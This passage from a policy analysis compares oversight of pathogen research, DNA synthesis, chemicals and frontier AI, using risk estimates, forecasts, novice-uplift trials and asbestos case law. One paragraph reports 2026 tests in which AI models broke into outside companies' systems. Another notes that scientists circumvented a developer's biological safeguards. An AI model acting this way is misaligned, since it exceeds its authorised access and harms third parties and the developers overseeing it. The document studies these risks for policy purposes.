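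Fouchier also multiplied the factors as if they were independent, but drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, the two measures together cannot reduce the spread by more than about a factor of ten. In three then-recent incidents, staff at CDC laboratories moved material out of high containment because they wrongly thought it was safe. Workers who received it would have had no reason to take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine.

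Fouchier's estimate of one escape in 33 billion years is also less certain than his calculation implies. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his safeguards work no better than ordinary ones, that possibility alone would mean an escape about once in 12 million years, using the less favorable of his starting figures. That risk is nearly 3,000 times larger than his estimate. Hansson raises the same concern, that the chance of expert error may be a large part of a risk.

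Scientists justified the ferret experiments partly as a way to recognize natural viruses that could cause a pandemic. The experiments would be less useful for this if, as Fouchier argues, the virus would spread poorly in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that only a quarter of the modified strains would be dangerous to people. The risk would then be a quarter as large, which they still consider exceptionally high, but health officials who used the experiments as a guide would respond to the wrong virus three times out of four.

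Fouchier has better support for his claim that the next influenza pandemic is much more likely to come from nature, since natural ones have occurred about every 30 years. But this doesn't make the laboratory risk acceptable, because that risk adds to the natural one.

### Gryphon Scientific's assessment

The National Institutes of Health hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to settle such questions. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) presents the results, mostly as comparisons between modified and natural viruses. Gryphon concluded that an influenza strain would pose more risk of a global pandemic than any known natural strain if it spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected. Every other combination of traits the team considered would be less dangerous than the natural 1918 virus.

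This supports a narrow ban better than a broad one. It also helps explain why the July 2026 policy, which depends on consequences, is hard to apply, since the same kind of modification can add a great deal of risk to one virus and almost none to another.

NIH had also asked for the absolute risk, meaning how often an accident would happen, but Gryphon lacked the data. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, explain that human error dominated the risk but almost nobody had measured its rate in laboratories. The only direct source they found was a study of bite injuries among veterinary technicians. For most other errors they borrowed rates from aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no comprehensive register of laboratory accidents and no count of its high-containment laboratories.

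Gryphon did offer a guess. The team knew of no infections in about 100 mostly seasonal-influenza laboratories over 20 years, but it supposed that three had happened without anyone reporting them. On that assumption, the laboratories would together cause a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, applied the same assumption to bird flu strains modified to spread through the air between mammals. Klotz, a fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, calculated:

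- three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.15% a year;
- multiplied by 0.03, because Gryphon estimated that stricter laboratories have far fewer infections;
- multiplied by 0.4%, Gryphon's chance that an infection leads to a pandemic;
- multiplied by 90 million deaths, if the virus infected a quarter of humanity and killed 5% of them.

The result is 16.4 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Klotz thought the true figure could be 50 times higher, because Gryphon may have underestimated the chance that one infected worker starts a pandemic.

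| Estimate for modified influenza | One pandemic in | Expected deaths per laboratory-year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years | 2,000 to 1.4 million |
| Klotz, with Gryphon's numbers | 5.6 million laboratory-years | 16.4 |
| Fouchier, for one facility | More than 33 billion years | Less than 0.003, if a pandemic killed 90 million |

Fouchier's figure is the least credible of the three, for the reasons above. Choosing between the other two is harder because it depends largely on how much safer the best laboratories are than average ones and how often an infected worker starts a pandemic. Klotz's total is less than a hundredth of the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, but he still wanted a ban, arguing that no ethics board would approve a study of human volunteers expected to kill 16 people a year.

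Millett and Snyder-Beattie instead estimate the yearly risk from all such research. They read Gryphon's report as giving a 0.002% to 0.1% chance a year that an accident in the United States would cause a pandemic. They double this to include deliberate misuse and multiply it by four to include other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8%. Gryphon put the deaths from an escaped natural influenza virus at 4 million to 80 million. Multiplying the two ranges gives 640 to 640,000 expected deaths a year.

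### Forecasts of epidemics that people cause

AI has no comparable accident rate, so researchers have asked people to estimate the probability directly. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change under various assumptions about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The table is based on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

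| Assumption | Median expert's risk for the year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The forecast fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is the most direct published evidence on two of the five regimes. But the experts judged the combined effect of AI companies keeping their most capable models' weights private and making their safeguards harder to defeat, and major economies requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The forecast doesn't separate the effects of the AI rules from those of the DNA rules, so it can't show that either is more valuable.

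Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the participants' forecasts then imply a risk of 1.5%, five times the baseline. But they may have chosen that figure because they imagined a distant future in which AI had advanced in many other ways too. When the institute surveyed another 77 people later in 2025, after the o3 result, their median estimate was 0.3%. The two panels differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that conditional forecasts can be a poor guide to what forecasters believe once the condition is met.

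*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses historical cases and expert judgment to model the risk of a lone attacker causing an epidemic. The estimated yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enables an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. This increase adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies that the average epidemic in the model kills about 1.4 million people.

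### Experiments with novices

These forecasts depend on how much AI helps people who lack laboratory skills. Reuel, Casper and colleagues argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that answering such questions requires a sound account of how AI could lead to harm and a robust way of testing it. The nonprofit Active Site has since run the largest test of whether beginners can do the laboratory work, which is one step in that process.

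*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either only the internet or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled part of the process of rebuilding a virus.

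*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. These percentages match four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate, but it does rule out a very large effect from the models Active Site tested.

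Before seeing the results, the 77 forecasters made a median prediction of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while generalist forecasters predicted 8% and 16%. This may be because experts forget how hard their subject's basic skills are for beginners, but the groups were too small to be sure of the ranking.

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), reports very different results for novices working on a computer instead of at a laboratory bench. Novices with AI beat those without it on seven of eight sets of biology tasks, and beat experts on three of the four sets for which researchers had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

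Together, the two studies suggest that in 2025 AI had greatly reduced the knowledge a beginner needed but not the manual skill. That conclusion is already dated, because AI models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. Neither study measured how much AI helps people who already have laboratory training, who might be the more dangerous group.

After the trial, Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters for new estimates, and 65 responded. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Based on their answers, the median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The forecasters expected a 2026 repeat to find a success rate of only 7% with AI, but forecasters in the earlier survey had badly underestimated how soon AI would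 match virologists on the troubleshooting test.

### From a forecast to expected deaths

A 0.3% chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people equals 300 expected deaths. But the middle half of the 77 forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, and an epidemic that meets the survey's definition could kill far more than 100,000 people. The table combines the forecasts with three possible death tolls: the 100,000 in the survey question, the 1.4 million implied by GovAI's model, and 20 million, roughly the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic.

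| Forecast for 2028 | 100,000 deaths | 1.4 million deaths | 20 million deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005% (25th percentile) | 5 | 70 | 1,000 |
| 0.3% (median) | 300 | 4,200 | 60,000 |
| 1% (75th percentile) | 1,000 | 14,000 | 200,000 |

The answers from the middle half of the forecasters differ by a factor of 40,000, and the full range is wider. The survey question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, some of which might kill fewer than 100,000 people.

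Whether the third premise holds depends on which figure is used. Chemical accidents in the United States kill somewhat more than 17 people in an ordinary year. Human-caused epidemics worldwide would be a smaller risk than those accidents under the smallest figure in the table, and about 10,000 times greater under the largest.

An official who thinks the three forecasts in the table are equally likely to be correct should estimate the chance of an epidemic from their average, about 0.44%, rather than their median. The highest forecast accounts for three quarters of that average, so the official could treat the risk as negligible only if they were confident that this forecast was wrong. The forecasts cover accidents as well as attacks, and include epidemics with no connection to AI, so only part of the total risk is relevant to AI rules.

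### Other harms from AI

There is less evidence on cyberattacks and loss of control. The main comparative source is a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, with 89 generalist forecasters and 80 experts. It is one of the few studies in which the same people judged several of these risks on a common scale. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups considered biological risk less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. But the median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median generalist gave it only 0.38%. Both groups made their forecasts before the public release of ChatGPT.

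The 2026 cases in which AI models broke into outside companies' systems during tests are actual events, not estimates. They show that a model can take harmful actions its developer did not intend, which some people had regarded as speculative. They are not yet enough to calculate how often such incidents happen, which would require knowing how many comparable tests developers ran and how many incidents nobody noticed. It is also unclear how often such a break-in would cause a death or major damage.

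These cases resemble the near misses that airlines report. Ritterson and Casagrande describe a 1974 crash near Washington that killed 92 people. Weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly crashed for the same reason, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. After the crash, the US government set up a no-blame system for reporting minor incidents, and airline accident rates have since fallen by about two thirds. Ritterson and Casagrande wanted a similar system for laboratories. AI developers could contribute to one now, while incidents are still mostly harmless.

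### Measured and judged risks

Regulators can directly measure only the risk of ordinary chemical accidents, because companies report more than 100 in an average year. They have to judge the risk of another Bhopal. For pathogen research, the rate of laboratory infections is partly measured, but estimates of what happens after the first infection come from models. Made-to-order DNA and benchtop synthesizers have no separate published estimate of expected deaths, and the closest figure is the forecast that combines screening with AI safeguards. For AI, researchers have measured how much certain models helped beginners with certain tasks, but they have relied on judgment to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe.

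An estimate based on measurements can also be corrected. If EPA underestimated the yearly rate of chemical releases, the next few years of reports would reveal the error. A forecast of a rare epidemic is much harder to test. If the true risk is 1% a year, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. If it is 0.005%, the chance is 99.95%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore be only about 1.1 times as likely under the lowest of the three forecasts as under the highest, which is too little evidence to settle a 200-fold disagreement.

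## Oversight and estimated risk side by side

The table below compares the five regimes as of early December 2026, including rules that governments have adopted but not yet begun to enforce. The first three columns describe US federal rules. The chemical and AI columns combine rules from several governments, so no single company faces everything in them.

| | Mail-order DNA and RNA | Benchtop synthesizers | Dual-use research | Chemicals | Frontier AI |
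| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Funding condition | Funding condition | Funding condition; statute for select agents | Treaty and statutes | EU and state statutes; company promises |
| Trigger | Order of 50 or more nucleotides by a federal grantee | Purchase of a new machine by a federal grantee | Possible consequences of the experiment; listed agent | Purpose, or quantity of a listed substance | Training compute; in US states, also revenue |
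| Coverage | Grantees and their suppliers | The same, but not machines already in use | Institutions with federal life-sciences funding; everyone, for select agents | All operators above the thresholds | EU: all developers above the threshold; states: mainly large ones |
| Prior approval | A screener checks each order | The machine refuses jobs a screener has not authorized | Outside review of potentially dangerous work; ban on funding dangerous work | EPA decision on new chemicals | None by statute; unpublished White House review |
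| Independent verification | NIST tests screeners and suppliers | NIST tests screeners and sets terms for offline use | Audits of up to 25% of negative attestations; select agent inspections | International and national inspectors | Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028; evaluators that companies invite |
| Reporting deadline | NIST has yet to set one | NIST has yet to set one | 24 hours for an unexpected dangerous result | 24 hours for suspicious sales of explosives precursors (EU) | 24 hours to 15 days (states) |
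| Highest penalty | Five years without funding; triple damages for fraud | The same | The same; $500,000 per violation for select agents | Death, if a chemical weapon kills someone (US) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, if higher (EU) |
| Best risk estimate | None of its own; 0.3% yearly chance of any human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 | None of its own | 16 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year, for modified influenza | About 17 fatal accidents a year in the US; no good estimate for disasters | Yearly epidemic risk rises from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matches expert virologists |

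The research estimate omits Fouchier's much lower figure, which rests on safety factors that his critics showed to be doubtful.

### Why the rows do not add up

Giving each cell a mark out of five and adding up the columns would be misleading, partly because some features multiply each other instead of adding. If an attorney general catches one offender in a hundred and fines each one caught $1 million, offenders pay $10,000 on average. If a regulator catches every offender and fines each $20,000, they pay twice as much, yet scoring by the size of fines would rank the first system higher. Coverage works in the same way, since a severe penalty has no effect on people whom the rule does not bind.

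The total would also depend on weights that nobody can derive from the rules. Chemicals are the strictest regime if legal force matters most. If the frequency of checks before a transaction matters most, DNA screening ranks higher for the buyers it covers, because a screener looks at every order, while officials rarely look at a chemical plant's daily work.

The table also describes the rules as written, not how they are enforced. EPA's accident program is backed by statute but has few inspectors. The DNA policy has no statutory basis, but if NIST receives its funding, the average DNA order may get more scrutiny than the average chlorine tank.

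### Reading the table

Within each regime, stricter rules mostly apply to greater dangers. The EU's accident law sets a lower quantity threshold for chlorine than for ammonia, which is less toxic. Laboratories must register to work with select agents but not with most other microbes. AI laws set extra requirements for the models that took the most computing to train. Regulators can do this without good estimates of absolute risk, because they only have to rank similar things.

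Some differences in oversight do not follow any estimated difference in risk. Rules for synthetic DNA can depend on federal funding or the age of the synthesizer, neither of which makes a strand more dangerous. Two AI developers with identical models can have different duties because one earned more money last year. When CISA's authority over chemical site security lapsed, the sites remained as attractive to attackers as before. The hazard is the same in each comparison, so these gaps can be identified without knowing the probability of a pandemic or an attack. A claim that the probabilities differ, for example because private laboratories are more careful than university ones, would need evidence.

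Comparisons between regimes are much less reliable. Suppose ten laboratories worldwide modified influenza viruses to spread between mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures would give them a combined 0.1% to 1% chance of starting a pandemic each year, which is between a third and three times the median forecast for human-caused epidemics of every kind. Klotz's figures would give them a chance of about 1 in 560,000, a tiny fraction of the forecast. Depending on which calculation is closer to the truth, the ban on funding this research addresses either one of the largest known sources of epidemic risk or almost none of that risk.

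The same problem prevents ranking research against AI. The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues expected AI, under certain conditions, to raise the yearly chance of a large epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. That would add 1,200 expected deaths a year if each epidemic killed 100,000 people, the survey's minimum. Klotz's figures imply about 160 expected deaths a year from the ten laboratories, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's imply up to 14 million. The AI figure falls inside that range, so the estimates cannot show whether the case for banning research is stronger than the case for licensing AI.

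Better evidence may narrow the ranges. Parry and colleagues found that forecasts of a major outbreak converged noticeably after the forecasters saw the results of the laboratory trial with novices. However, the forecasters also saw each other's forecasts, and people tend to move toward other people's answers even without better evidence.

### One project, three sets of rules

Suppose scientists want to know whether an animal virus could adapt to infect people, so that others can start on a vaccine early. The virus is not a select agent. Three teams propose the same project.

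A university team that wants a federal grant to change which hosts a virus can infect must assess the project with its university committee before applying, because that change is one of the seven outcomes in the July 2026 policy. If the work has a substantial risk of producing a dangerous virus, the government will not fund it. If that result is merely possible, an outside body reviews the project, and the team must redesign the experiments so that they cannot produce one. From October 2027, the team must also buy its DNA from a listed supplier.

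A company with no federal funding proposes the project and pays for it itself. The government encourages equivalent oversight but does not require it, and the company may buy DNA from any supplier. Under advisory guidelines from 2023, suppliers should still check its orders, but the new DNA policy will replace the relevant parts of those guidelines once it is fully in force, according to the CITI Program. The U.S. government notes in the research policy that export controls still apply. The Select Agent Program would also apply if the virus were on its list.

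If the company accepts a single federal life-sciences grant, even for unrelated work, it must evaluate all its life-sciences research, because the policy's definition of a research institution includes corporations. It would then have to report the virus project to its main funding agency every year, but could still go ahead with it.

Another team works only on computers, using AI to predict which changes would matter. The research policy exempts this work, even when it is federally funded, unless the proposal includes plans to make the virus or involves an entity of concern. The DNA rules do not apply because the team orders no DNA. The state AI laws apply to the model's developer, not its users, and only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations, far more than specialized biology models have generally used.

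There is a reason to treat the computational team more leniently, because it makes nothing that could infect anyone and, as the Congressional Research Service points out, AI-generated designs may not be viable. But the university and the company would both hold the same virus, so someone worried about accidents would want the same review for both.

### Safeguards in sequence

Several of the regimes apply to successive steps toward the same harm. Someone trying to start an epidemic might ask an AI model for help, then need to obtain DNA and do the laboratory work. The model's safeguards apply at the first step and DNA screening at the second. If the safeguards stop a share a of attempts and screening stops a share b of those that remain, the remaining risk is proportional to (1 − a)(1 − b).

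Suppose there are 100 attempts, and that regulators could improve screening so that it stops 90% of the attempts that reach it instead of 80%. (All the numbers here are invented.)

| Model safeguards stop | Attempts that succeed if screening stops 80% | Attempts that succeed if screening stops 90% | Attempts the improvement prevents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 2 | 1 | 1 |

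The improvement halves the remaining risk in both rows, but it prevents five times as many successful attempts where the model safeguards are weak. If it costs $100 million and each successful attempt would cause ten expected deaths, the cost per death averted is $2 million in the first row and $10 million in the second. An official willing to pay $5 million per death averted would approve it only in the first case. The right strictness for DNA screening therefore depends on how well AI companies' safeguards work, and vice versa. If a government loosens one, tightening the other becomes more worthwhile.

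The value of b also depends on the share of orders screened. If screening catches 90% of dangerous orders but only 60% of orders go through it, b is 54%. Software that caught 99% would raise b only to about 59%, whereas screening every order with the existing software would raise it to 90%. The 54% figure is optimistic because it assumes that attackers choose suppliers at random.

An attacker could try to order dangerous DNA by mail or make it on a benchtop synthesizer. If screening stopped 90% of dangerous mail orders but controls on synthesizers stopped only 50% of dangerous jobs, an attacker with access to both would use a synthesizer, and the stricter rule would accomplish little. This is the best argument for regulating the two alike, and it does not depend on how likely an epidemic is.

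The formula also helps to interpret the forecast that AI safeguards and mandatory DNA screening together would cut the yearly epidemic risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, or about 32% of its original level. If every attempt had to pass both safeguards, the forecast would fit equally well whether each safeguard stopped 43% of the attempts that reached it or one stopped 68% and the other none.

Multiplying the two shares is correct only if the attempts that get past the model safeguards are no more likely than average to get past screening. Skilled attackers may be better at getting past both. Suppose that novices make 90 of 100 attempts and experts make ten. Model safeguards stop 80% of the novices and none of the experts, and screening stops 90% of the novices and 20% of the experts. Over all 100 attempts, the safeguards would stop 72% and screening would stop 83%, so the formula predicts that about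 five will succeed. But about ten would succeed, and experts would make eight of those.

Some evidence suggests that trained people can get past model safeguards. The Congressional Research Service describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said that "working scientists" had used its models in ways that circumvented its biological safeguards. Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm.

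Independence also fails if defeating one safeguard weakens the other. NIST has warned that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools would miss, so screening may work worst against people who have already bypassed a model's safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to authorize NIST to test screening tools against AI-designed sequences, which would show how serious this problem is. One safeguard can also strengthen the other. If an AI company reported a suspicious user and the FBI warned DNA suppliers, the two safeguards together would stop more than the formula predicts.

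The formula describes deliberate attacks, not laboratory accidents. A scientist whose modified virus escapes would have passed the customer check honestly, so protection against accidents depends almost entirely on research rules and laboratory safety.

### Comparisons with nuclear power, aviation and medicine

Most published comparisons between AI and other dangerous technologies focus on which rules AI regulators should copy. In August 2026 the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biology and AI, concluded that biological risks increasingly resemble a hybrid of nuclear and cyber risks but remain distinct from both. It recommends managing AI models, biological design tools and automated laboratories as one interacting system. Federal rules would apply to AI systems above set levels of both compute and biological capability, and to all laboratories in proportion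 to their risk. This approach accounts for how successive safeguards combine better than five separate regimes do, but a mistake in a single framework's thresholds would affect everything it covers.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that draws on nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. One proposal, "affirmative safety", would require developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below preset thresholds. Other proposals draw on nuclear liability law and on the reporting of accidents and near misses. The review finds this literature quite optimistic about adapting proven frameworks. That optimism seems premature for affirmative safety, because a company cannot show that a risk is below a threshold while informed forecasts of it differ 200-fold. Incident reporting does not have this problem and would help to reduce the disagreement.

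*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed approval system for frontier AI, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. The system would regulate models from early development until after release, partly to protect them against theft, and would have developers estimate a model's capabilities at checkpoints during training. It would be stricter than any of the state laws, which require little before release. However, aircraft certification relies on detailed technical standards for wings, engines and controls, and AI regulators would have to write equivalent standards almost from scratch.

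The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that regulation and innovation are compatible. It cites thalidomide, a drug that caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies and led to stricter control of medicines. It also credits regulation and international safety protocols with contributing to a more than 1,000-fold improvement in aviation safety. Rules surely helped, but so did jet engines, radar and lessons from many crashes, and the figure does not separate their effects. Aviation is also a more encouraging example of regulation than American chemical plants, where accidents still kill people every year under a regulatory program that has existed since the 1990s.

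### What compliance costs

Few public cost figures exist outside chemical regulation. EPA expects its 2026 proposal to save companies roughly $240 million a year. That averages about $21,000 per facility, but most of the savings would go to the refineries and chemical plants that would otherwise have to consider safer technology.

At $10 million per death averted, preventing the 3,787 confirmed deaths at Bhopal would have been worth about $38 billion. The duties that EPA wants to remove would pay for themselves if they prevented one such disaster every 160 years, even if they prevented no ordinary accidents. No accident record is long enough to show whether they would, so that is a matter of judgment.

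*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) proposes an automated screening method that would keep customers' orders confidential. It argues that the method may flag so few harmless sequences that experts would not have to check its results. If NIST's tests confirmed this, stricter screening would cost much less.

AI companies' safety spending is harder to judge from outside, because the cost of testing a model for dangerous abilities is hard to separate from the cost of ordinary product testing. The Belfer Center proposes offsetting part of the burden with tax credits, preference in government purchasing and protection from some liability for organizations that adopt audits and other safeguards. Tax credits would turn some of the private cost into public spending, where the rule of equal marginal cost fits better.

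Delay may be the largest burden that oversight places on biological research, but it does not appear in any budget. Suppose a laboratory spends $750,000 a year on the staff and equipment for a project that the government has suspended. If the staff and equipment sit idle, an 18-month suspension wastes more than $1.1 million, about 30 times the $37,000 fee that EPA charges most companies to review a new chemical. The loss is smaller if the staff can move to other work, and larger if the project would have led to a vaccine.

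## Whether inconsistency justifies loosening the stricter regime

People who find a rule burdensome often point out that the government tolerates something worse. For example, a microbiologist with a suspended influenza project could ask why refineries may still keep hydrofluoric acid near cities. The comparison proves little on its own, but it has a serious economic argument behind it.

Every rule takes inspectors' hours, companies' money or scientists' time. If the strictest part of one rule prevents very few deaths, and the same effort would prevent many more elsewhere, keeping that part leads to more deaths overall. Anyone who defends it has to explain why the people it protects matter more than the larger number who could have been saved.

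This argument concerns the last increment of strictness in each rule and does not depend on which risk is larger. Suppose one disease kills 1,000 people a year and nobody knows how to prevent it, while another kills ten people a year, five of whom could be saved for $1 million a year. A government that spends only on the second disease treats the smaller risk more strictly without wasting money.

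### The sheer size fallacy

In public debate, people tend to drop the part about effort and simply compare the sizes of the risks. Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, calls this the sheer size fallacy. In outline:

1. People accept X.
2. Y is a smaller risk than X.
3. Therefore people should accept Y.

Hansson gives the example of someone who defends a chemical exposure because it is less dangerous than lightning. His reply, reprinted in Curry's (2013) blog post *Fallacies of risk*, is that nobody gets to choose between the exposure and the lightning. Comparing two risks can guide a decision directly only if they are alternatives in that decision. For a pesticide, the useful comparison is with other pesticides or other ways of protecting the crop.

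Hansson adds that people seldom accept a risk by itself; they accept it together with its benefits. Towns keep tanks of chlorine because it makes drinking water safe, so accepting the tanks does not justify an equally dangerous activity that does less good. Other large risks are unavoidable. Influenza will keep passing from animals to people whatever governments decide, so Fouchier could not justify the risk of a laboratory escape by showing that natural pandemics are more likely.

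Apparent acceptance of a risk can also be a mistake, or not the result of a decision at all. The federal security program for high-risk chemical sites lapsed in 2023 because one senator objected to renewing it and the Senate left for its summer recess, even though the House had voted almost unanimously for renewal. A DNA supplier could not fairly cite the lapse as proof that Americans accept such dangers.

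The economic argument avoids the fallacy only where the same effort could move from one use to the other, because the two uses are then alternatives in a single decision.

### Asbestos and toothpicks

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, the US federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, mixed good and bad versions of the argument from inconsistency. The ruling ended the first broad federal ban on asbestos.

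In 1989, after ten years of work and a review of more than 100 studies, EPA ordered companies to stop making, importing and selling almost all asbestos products, in three stages ending in the late 1990s. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Without discounting, that is about $2 million to $4 million per life, which is not extravagant. But brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three quarters of the benefit, and banning several of the other products would cost far more per life.

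| Product banned | Lives EPA expected to save by 2000 | Cost | Cost per life saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.6 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.3 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.3 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

Companies that made or used asbestos products sued, and the court threw out most of EPA's asbestos ban, mainly because the Toxic Substances Control Act required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" way to protect people adequately. The Act listed the options, from a total ban down to warning labels and disposal rules. The judges concluded that EPA had to start with the mildest option, calculate its costs and benefits, and move to a stricter one only if the milder one would not protect people adequately. EPA had compared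 only two situations, no new regulation and no asbestos. It had considered five versions of the ban, but they differed only in their dates.

The judges also faulted EPA for refusing to weigh the dangers of asbestos substitutes, because they counted a death from a substitute the same as a death from asbestos. Engineers hired by EPA were unsure that older cars would stop safely with asbestos-free replacement brakes, and one expected the extra deaths from skidding to outweigh the health benefits. The court said it would have been tempted to uphold the brake ban if the only dispute had been over the figures for asbestos deaths and costs. For pipe, the likely substitutes were PVC and ductile iron, and EPA conceded that making either might cause about as much cancer as making asbestos pipe.

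Two more objections concerned EPA's calculations. The agency had adopted a new way of estimating exposure after the public hearings closed, so nobody could challenge it in time. It had also counted lives saved only until 2000 and treated later ones as an unquantified benefit, which it used to defend the most expensive bans.

In a footnote to *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the court agreed with the petitioners that EPA regularly rejected rules that would save more lives for less money. It gave the example of swallowed toothpicks, which it expected to kill more than a dozen Americans over the next 13 years. That was more than twice the number of deaths that the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would prevent, at a cost of about a quarter of a billion dollars.

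By Hansson's test, the comparison with PVC is sound, but the one with toothpicks is not. A town laying a water main has to choose some kind of pipe, so the cancer risks of asbestos, PVC and iron pipe are alternatives in one decision, whereas no one has to choose between asbestos pipe and toothpicks. To show that EPA was wasting effort, the court would have needed to know how many toothpick deaths a rule could prevent and at what cost, but it cited neither figure. It compared all toothpick deaths with only the preventable asbestos deaths.

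The court had also just criticized the asbestos figure. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, and the judges noted that a 20-year-old starting work then would still be at risk more than 30 years after EPA stopped counting. Deaths from swallowed toothpicks have no such delay, so a 13-year window captures nearly all of them but misses many asbestos deaths.

None of this undermines the ruling, because the court's main objections do not depend on the footnote. But the $128 million to $227 million that the pipe ban would have cost stayed with the makers and buyers of pipe, and no official collected it to spend on a deadlier hazard.

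### After the ruling

The decision affected far more than one rule. Rothschild (2024) writes that EPA stopped using this power to ban chemicals and that the law was long considered a dead letter. The court had required EPA to show that every milder option would fail, which is hard to do when the evidence about those options is poor.

The phrase "least burdensome" dated from 1976, when its Senate sponsor argued, as the Fifth Circuit noted, that EPA should not impose one control if a less burdensome one would work. Congress removed the phrase in 2016. EPA must now review chemicals already in use and restrict those that pose too great a risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025). It may not consider cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, but it does when choosing the restriction.

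In March 2024 EPA used the amended law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of raw asbestos known to enter the country. The rule covers equipment for making chlorine, sheet gaskets, oilfield brake blocks, and replacement brakes and gaskets, with deadlines from a few months to several years. Chemical trade associations sued because they thought the ban went too far, as did the steelworkers' union and a group of health organizations, doctors and firefighters, who thought it did not go far enough. EPA considered rewriting the rule in 2025 but dropped the idea that July.

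At the June 2026 hearing, the government's lawyer, Laura Glickman, used consistency to argue for strictness. She said that if EPA could not ban asbestos, "it's unclear under what circumstances EPA could ever ban a chemical", according to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization, one of the parties (ADAO, 2026).

In *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the agency's asbestos ban on November 19, 2026, because no petitioner had shown that the ban injured it or its members. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) describes how each group failed. The trade associations addressed injury in one sentence, the union named no exposed worker, and the court found the firefighters' fears too conjectural, even though their rate of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, is twice the general population's.

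The ban is therefore in force, but the court has not decided whether it is lawful. Two months earlier, another panel of the same court struck down EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. In 2020 EPA had found that 47 of the solvent's 53 uses posed an unreasonable risk (Bergeson 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). The 2024 rule banned 40 uses and restricted the other 13. The court held that EPA had to judge each use separately and regulate only as far as necessary (Jones 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*).

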